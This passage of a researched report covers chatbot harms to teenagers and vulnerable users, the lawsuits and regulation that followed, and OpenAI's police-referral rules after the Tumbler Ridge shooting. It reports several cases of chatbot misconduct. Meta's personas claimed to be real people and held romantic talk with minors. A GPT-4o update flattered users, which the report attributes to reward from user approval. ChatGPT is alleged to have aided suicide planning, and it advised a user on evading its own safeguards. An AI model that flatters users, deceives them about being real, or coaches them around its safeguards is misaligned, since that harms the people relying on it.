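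His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on October 22, 2024. Her central claim was that the company and its founders had knowingly designed and marketed a predatory chatbot to children, according to a summary by Common Sense Media (2024), a non-profit that rates media and technology for families.

By the next day Character.AI had announced new safeguards. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention lifeline if they typed certain words, and stricter filtering for under-18s. The company also promised a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters were not real people. It had probably started this work before Garcia filed her suit, since it could hardly have built everything overnight. But the lawsuit very likely determined the timing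 of the announcement, which came almost eight months after Setzer's death.

Two Texas families sued Character.AI that December. Within days, The Jordan Times reported that the company had developed a separate model for under-18s that gave more conservative answers. Characters described as therapists or doctors would carry a note that they could not replace professional advice.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed because she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the replies as speech. Section 230, the law that had blocked the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit, is also a weaker defence for a chatbot company because the company's own software writes the replies.

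On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to at most two hours a day until then, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company also introduced age assurance. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, confirms that the ban took effect on November 25.

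The evidence that outside pressure caused the ban is unusually good, because Character.AI itself attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the company announced the ban, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company also had relatively little to lose, since under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand. The pop-ups and the separate model had been what Ananny and Gillespie call exceptions, small concessions that left the product as it was. The ban removed the main feature for all under-18s, but only after another year of lawsuits and inquiries.

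Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026. The settlement avoided a trial that might have revealed what Character.AI knew about teenagers in distress before Setzer died.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. It did not say how much of the trouble was legal, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the cause. The court approved bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI ended teen chat voluntarily, so a buyer might be free to restore it where state law allows.

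### Meta's leaked rulebook

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but tightened some controls. Four months later, a leak showed what behavior Meta had decided to allow from its chatbots.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, and the replies marked acceptable included one praising the body of an eight-year-old. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had deleted these passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone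 called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned. The rules did not require medical advice to be accurate, for example, and did not stop a chatbot from telling users that it was a real person. Reuters published a second article that day about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment. A Meta chatbot persona called "Big sis Billie" had assured him she was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there in March and died of his injuries. Meta had deleted the passages that caused the most outrage, which were about children, even though the death Reuters reported was an adult's.

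A senator opened an investigation the next day. On August 25, a coalition of 44 attorneys general cited the leaked rules in a letter to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

Meta announced what it called interim rules on August 29. It would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to refer them to expert help. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. The leak explains the rule on romance better than the others. Those were probably influenced by Common Sense Media tests, published by the Washington Post on August 28, in which Meta's chatbot discussed suicide plans with teen accounts.

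In October 2025 Meta promised controls that would let parents switch off chats with AI characters. On January 23, 2026, before those controls were ready, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had a new version. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, its general assistant. New Mexico's case against Meta was about to go to trial. Emails from the case soon showed that Meta's child safety staff had warned in early 2024 about romantic chatbots involving minors. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

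Meta described both the August rules and the January suspension as temporary. The most durable measure was a New Mexico judge's order in August 2026, which barred Meta's chatbots from romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors but covers only that state.

### The update that flattered too much

OpenAI's frankest admission about its testing followed public posts by users, not a lawsuit, a leak or an official inquiry. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the updated model agreed with almost anything. They posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and, in one case, congratulated a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

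OpenAI explained the fault in two posts, the second on May 2. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, engineers train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery.

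Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and safety, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small share of users to see whether they liked it. The automated results were good and the users were pleased, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so it had no measurements to check the experts' impression against. The company released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

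OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them well. It also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The public caught the flattery, which OpenAI had not tested for, and the company reacted within days because a single screenshot made the problem obvious. Evidence that a chatbot has slowly deepened one person's despair over several months is harder to share.

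### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later confided in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

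They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. If they are right, the first warning came from OpenAI's software, which was not connected to any effective response. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

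On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in crisis. The company conceded that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. A model might recommend a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also confirmed that exposure had sped up this disclosure, writing that it had planned to publish the details after its next major update but had decided not to wait because of recent "heartbreaking cases".

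OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 34 days after the lawsuit. A parent could link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and turn off its memory. OpenAI would notify the parent if its systems detected that the teenager was in acute distress. These controls worked only if the family set them up, a weakness they shared with Instagram's parental supervision tools.

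In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users at the time, this came to about 1.2 million people a week. The company said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's answers.

By February 2026 a California court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI planned to let adult users name a trusted contact it could notify if the user seemed to need support. It asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court. The request is fair, because most of what outsiders know about the users' conversations with ChatGPT comes from what the plaintiffs chose to share.

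### ChatGPT for Teens

Character.AI's whole business was companion characters, whereas Meta could suspend its characters and still offer teenagers an assistant. OpenAI had no separate companion feature to remove, because teenagers used ChatGPT both for homework and to discuss private matters. It decided to keep teenagers as users and change how ChatGPT responded to them.

In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to predict which users were under 18, based on signs such as when they were active and what they discussed. On August 18 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) lists reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours, and "Study Hours" in which ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI also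 promised to alert parents to signs of eating disorders and to make the chatbot express fewer personal feelings.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The table gives the main findings.

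| What OpenAI advertised | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Refusal of explicit sexual role play | It worked |
| Alerts to parents about dangerous conversations | No alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, although testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Support for teenagers in crisis | ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals that the testers thought necessary |
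| Less friend-like behaviour | ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person |
| Detection of teenagers registered as adults | Adult accounts never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 |
| Study mode that parents can schedule | Teenagers could ask for the answer or leave the mode by deleting a tag |

Testing before and after the launch is better evidence than a single test because it gives some idea of what the new features changed. Some protections were weaker after the launch. The institute cannot rule out that OpenAI also changed the underlying model during those weeks, but a parent would face the same risk whatever the cause.

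OpenAI objected that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The missing alerts may be the best example of this. Testers did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so OpenAI's software may require a pattern before it sends one, to avoid frightening parents over a single ambiguous message. But the testers' messages were explicit, and few parents would guess that a new account needs a history before the alerts work.

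The institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings. Common Sense Media had also worked with OpenAI in January, when the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on AI and children.

### The FTC asks seven companies

On September 11, 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the FTC voted 3–0 to issue 6(b) orders about chatbots that act as companions. It sent the orders, which require answers but do not allege wrongdoing, to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

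The FTC (2025) asked how the companies made money from users' engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforced age limits and what they did with personal information from conversations. The answers would help settle many of the disputes in the lawsuits, such as whether a company had tested, before a child died, how its chatbot behaved in long conversations.

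The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost fifteen months after it issued the orders. Its earlier study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year. The orders may still have had an effect. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors seven weeks after the orders, and mentioned regulators' questions when it explained why. The wider FTC investigation of AI companies that CBS News reported in September 2026 is separate.

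### The states sue OpenAI

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, accusing the company and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that they filed separately in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly argue that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, an accusation the Arizona Attorney General's Office also makes in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving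 Arizonans*.

Parents who sue over a death have to persuade a court that the chatbot helped cause it, while a state that sues over deception can concentrate on whether OpenAI misled the public and use the deaths as evidence that the product was dangerous. Some of that evidence comes from the parents' lawsuits, which Iowa's petition cites, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). The states also complain of dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and the collection of children's data. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

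The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They have followed the approach that won New Mexico $942 million from Meta by August, but the group is much smaller than the coalition that sued Meta in 2023, and only Arizona among them has a Democratic attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In its defence, it pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, which followed earlier lawsuits. The courts may have to decide how well these safeguards work.

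Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had also signed the August 2025 letter. When she announced her suit fourteen months later, she quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

### Who writes the chatbot laws

California's legislature passed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on the day the FTC announced its orders. New York already had a narrower law, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described California's as the first to require specific safety protocols for such chatbots. The governor signed the bill that October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. People harmed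 by a violation can sue.

State legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and at least a dozen became law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington were among the first states to act that year. Most of the bills require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Washington's law also forbids some ways of keeping minors engaged, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for gifts to maintain the relationship, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

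Technology companies helped to shape some of these bills. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a new Oregon law. They had a similar structure to Oregon's but differed from it in ways that favoured companies:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could cover popular products from Google and Meta.
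- They limited who could sue. Under the strictest versions, only the attorney general could enforce the law.
- They narrowed the duties towards children. Hawaii's applied only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Critics suspect that lobbyists supplied the wording. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about this. Legislators often copy one another, so similar wording alone does not prove that Google wrote it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted from lawmakers.

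The industry has a serious argument for the rule on knowledge. A company that is liable whenever it should have guessed that a user was a child has a reason to check everyone's age or study their behaviour closely. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is harder to defend. A teenager in distress faces the same risk whether the chatbot has its own app or is built into Instagram, and Meta's rulebook concerned built-in chatbots.

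Letting only attorneys general sue could matter even more. Bereaved parents brought the first cases against Character.AI and OpenAI, well before any state sued either company. A chatbot law without a private right to sue would not necessarily block families from bringing older kinds of claim, such as negligence, but it would not give them a new kind. Enforcement of the law would depend on the attorney general's budget and interest.

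### Useful and private conversations

Many people who bring their troubles to a chatbot may benefit. In March 2026, the health research organisation KFF found that one in six American adults had used AI in the previous year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, according to KQ2's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots*. Among those aged 18 to 29, 28% had done so. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported that a chatbot designed for therapy, which they tested with 210 adults, reduced symptoms of depression considerably more than being on a waiting list did. They monitored the conversations for safety, however, so an unsupervised general chatbot may not do as well.

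In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans and age verification cut children off from beneficial tools, and prefers parental controls and narrow measures against documented harms. FIRE, a free speech group, objects to a New York bill that would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm, ending the conversation at that moment. It notes that courts have blocked similar social media restrictions under the First Amendment.

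These safety measures also reduce users' privacy. To alert a parent, OpenAI has to scan what a teenager writes, and some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they can't safely talk at home. Software that estimates age has to examine adults' habits too.

Supporters of the safeguards can argue that most of them do not silence anyone. California's law requires a procedure for people in crisis and leaves adults free to discuss what they like. Parental alerts apply only to linked accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute mostly found that ChatGPT offered too little help in a crisis, which does not suggest excessive caution. This argument works well for referrals to crisis services but not for a 24-hour shutdown. Character.AI's ban falls in between because it removed harmless conversations along with dangerous ones, but the product was made for entertainment and companionship.

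The hardest question is what a chatbot should do after it has recommended a helpline and the person keeps typing. In an amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI once instructed its model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told it to stay in the conversation. They regard this change as a fatal weakening of the rules. A clinician might well prefer the later instruction, because a sudden refusal can feel like rejection, but that instruction is safe only if the model's judgment stays reliable over hundreds of messages.

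In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave the desired answer in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The tests graded only the model's replies. OpenAI has not published data on what happened to the people who received such replies, and outside researchers cannot collect it without access to the conversations.

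## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's rule for calling the police

The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages and that nobody acted on the flags. In June 2025, OpenAI staff read another user's flagged conversations about gun violence, debated whether to call the Canadian police, and closed the account without calling. The following February the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Unlike Facebook in Myanmar, which activists had spent years trying to alert to incitement, OpenAI had found the conversations through its own system. The press revealed that the company had decided not to call the police.

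### From a flag to a ban

In 2025, OpenAI publicly described its referral threshold, the test it applied before reporting a user to the police. Gizmodo reported that if ChatGPT detected that someone was planning to harm others, the conversation went to human reviewers, who could tell the police if they judged the threat imminent.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) and a letter OpenAI later sent to the Canadian government describe how the company handled Van Rootselaar's account:

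1. Over several days she described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her posts.
2. Reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. About a dozen employees joined the debate, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.
3. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy.
4. The leaders decided that the case fell below the referral threshold.

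OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A case could fall short if reviewers doubted that the user was serious or saw no sign that the user would act soon. OpenAI told the Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Those are reasonable concerns, but banning a user doesn't warn the people nearby, and Van Rootselaar's ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

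### Sixteen days in February

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) says 27 other people were wounded. After OpenAI learned of the shooting, it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

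The June ban became public on February 20, when the Journal and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported it. OpenAI confirmed the ban, but the Journal's account of the staff debate came from unnamed people familiar with it, so the exposure was partly a leak.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, where four ministers met company representatives on February 24. Solomon complained afterwards that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety protocols. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if they did not come very quickly. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI sent Solomon its letter.

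### What the new rule drops and what it keeps

In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its referral criteria "more flexible". A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of the planned violence with ChatGPT, but the risk must still be imminent and credible. The company had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases.

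O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users to local helplines, get better at catching banned users who came back, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags potential violence. After Solomon later spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

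She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

In the letter, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago" and said OpenAI had changed its referral protocol over the same period. If that is right, the company relaxed its criteria before the shooting, and neither the deaths nor the ministers caused the most important change. The lawsuits and press reports of late 2025 about other deaths linked to ChatGPT might have caused it, but OpenAI has given no exact date. Early coverage presented the new rule as a response to the ministers. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reported that OpenAI was making immediate changes after the government had called it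 out. Pressure from Ottawa better explains the direct line to Canadian police, which O'Leary said the ministers had requested.

If the earlier date is right, OpenAI also missed a second chance to refer the account to police. O'Leary said the company would refer the June account "if it were discovered today". So when OpenAI relaxed its criteria, it probably already had the records of a banned user who met the new ones, and apparently nobody went back to check. Applying a new rule to old bans for violence takes much less work than scanning live conversations.

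At first it was unclear whether the relaxed criteria applied outside Canada, as Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* noted. On April 28, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes the same rule without limiting it to any country. Software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". The statement does not list those criteria, so outsiders can't apply them to a sample conversation and check whether they reach the same decision as OpenAI.

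### Lawsuits in two countries

Days before that statement, Altman had apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in a letter that a local newspaper published. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

By then, the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived a gunshot to the head, had already filed the first family's suit in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March, according to *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026). The families of seven victims, including Maya, sued for negligence on April 29 in federal court in California, where OpenAI is based, according to *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026). Survivors filed 30 more suits there in early September, according to The New York Times (2026).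 Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September suits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, of blocking recommendations to alert the police. This is a more serious accusation than misjudging a threshold, and OpenAI denies it. According to Sophie Zhang, concern for the company's image led Facebook to give a problem higher priority, whereas the plaintiffs allege that the same concern led OpenAI to withhold a warning.

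British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral, that management refused, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) notes that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

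OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports its argument that the police officers, mental health workers and school officials who could testify are in British Columbia, where a California subpoena can't reach them. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, responded that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police. Each side is right about part of the evidence, since the records of what OpenAI knew are mostly in California, while the people who know what the police would have done with a call are mostly in British Columbia.

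### The conversations come out

For seven months the public knew almost nothing about what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT had written to each other. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones then reviewed large parts of both accounts and published a first article on September 24. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of weapons, and on the day of the attack Van Rootselaar was asking about school shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests but also advised her on how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

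On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for the passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that the logs should stay sealed, citing provincial privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She said a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems. The logs should help outsiders judge whether the messages of June 2025 fell short of OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police. The province has described the messages as explicit threats, while OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning.

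Official inquiries have moved more slowly. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, but got no adequate answer. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The investigation covers how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies, including whether those replies might influence what people do. As of late November, the commissioner's *Newsroom* page listed no findings on the shooting. Canadian regulators found in May that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, but that inquiry began in 2023 and concerned other matters.

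Canada does not appear to have passed a law on police referrals by early December 2026. In February, federal ministers were drafting a bill on privacy and online harms and had not decided whether it would cover chatbots. The B.C. government (2026) has asked for national standards with clear reporting thresholds. Until Parliament adopts such standards, OpenAI's rule is voluntary, and the company can tighten, loosen or drop it. Eby told reporters in February that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

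### Would a call have stopped the attack?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June account to the police. She did not say that a referral would have prevented the shooting, though many readers may have assumed she did.

Even the narrower claim is hard to check. OpenAI made it after the attack, and a passage that looked like fantasy in June 2025 reads very differently now. The new rule also still requires an imminent risk, yet the attack came almost eight months after the ban. If the June messages meet the new rule, either "imminent" covers a long period or OpenAI saw signs of urgency that it has not described.

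If OpenAI had called the police, it would have reached a force that already knew Van Rootselaar. Global News reported in *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) that officers had visited her home several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment. Police had also seized guns from the home a couple of years earlier but had to return them after a successful court petition. The RCMP said it had never seized the two guns it believed she used (Global News, 2026). Officers might have responded to OpenAI's call with another visit and found no grounds to do more.

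But a report from OpenAI would have given police new information. A young person who spends days describing shootings calls for a different response than one who is only in distress, particularly in a home that has had guns. Police might have searched for weapons, asked a court to keep them away from her, or warned the school. The evidence supports the province's claim that a call "could" have prevented the attack, but nobody has shown that it would have.

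OpenAI may have had a better chance to alert police through the second account. Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT on the day she killed eight people, so her later conversations were much closer to the attack and might have met even the old threshold for calling the police. If OpenAI's software never flagged them, no reviewer would have seen them, and a more flexible referral rule would have made no difference. In that case, OpenAI's promise to catch banned users who return matters more than its new referral criteria.

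### The arithmetic of a lower threshold

Very few users are planning an attack, so if a company reported many more people to the police, even a small error rate would lead it to report far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90 of them, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless users, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to report, under either a strict rule or a looser one.

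| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| On the service | 100 | About 100 million |
| Flagged | 90 | 100,000 |
| Reported under the strict rule | 30 | 1,000 |
| Reported under the looser rule | 60 | 10,000 |

If the company sent every flag straight to the police, about one report in 1,100 would concern a dangerous person. If reviewers checked the flags first, it would be one in 34 under the strict rule and one in 168 under the looser rule. With the looser rule, the company would find 30 more dangerous people but report 9,000 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional dangerous person. If only 10 users were planning violence and all the rates stayed the same, it would report 3,000 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

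Some people would accept 300 needless police visits for a chance to stop one shooting, though Van Rootselaar's history of contacts with the police suggests that a visit may not prevent one. The needless visits would also do harm, since officers who expect a would-be killer may arrive armed at the home of someone who was writing a novel.

OpenAI's real error rates may be much better or worse than these. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team who now runs the non-profit Maiden Labs, says that reviewers can learn more about a user's intentions from a long conversation than from a web search. He also says that false alarms come from people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent convincing threats to test the chatbot.

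### Privacy and the case for a legal duty

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to holding chatbot companies liable for not reporting what users write in private. He thinks a duty to report would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares chatbots to email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report on.

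*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that a company penalised for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, will pass on ambiguous cases and leave the police to sort them out. It also warns that people who use chatbots to work through difficult emotions would become more guarded. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have steered them towards help.

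Supporters of regulation can reply that much of this monitoring already exists. OpenAI's software scans conversations and its staff read the ones it flags, so a legal threshold would partly replace the company's own rule. The comparison with email is also imperfect, since OpenAI's chatbot writes the replies its users receive, which Google does not do for email. Owen and Hayes argue in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a new online harms law immediately. Taylor Owen, who also sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, told Osman that ministers were wrong to use the threat of a law merely to get companies to regulate themselves.

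This reply supports a duty to publish a clear threshold better than it supports a duty to report more people. Parliament could require companies to publish a threshold without requiring them to report more people, and an independent body could then check whether a company followed its own rule. Geist's worry about surveillance would still apply if the law penalised companies for failing to detect threats, because they would then have a reason to scan more.

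Marple suggests a compromise in which chatbot companies would report suspicious activity to regulators, as banks must report transactions that may be linked to crime. If specialists screened the reports first, police would visit fewer harmless users. But the specialists would have the same difficulty picking out rare threats among many harmless users, and a government office would collect the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

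The American law on child sexual abuse material gives some idea of how many reports a legal duty can produce. Companies must report such material, and OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Those cases are easier to judge than descriptions of a shooting, which may be a threat, a story or a symptom of illness. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in itself, and software can match known images. O'Leary promised Canada more transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many users the company reports for violence and how many of them the police consider dangerous.

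## Grok and sexualised images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted sexualised pictures of women and children on X, the social network xAI owns. These posts were public, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to judge whether one user's private messages were a real threat. Consumer groups had predicted such images more than four months earlier, and rival companies' tools already blocked them. X began to limit the feature about ten days after the surge in these images started, sooner than companies had acted in most earlier cases. By then, regulators in several countries were demanding answers.

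### Taylor Swift and Microsoft's filter

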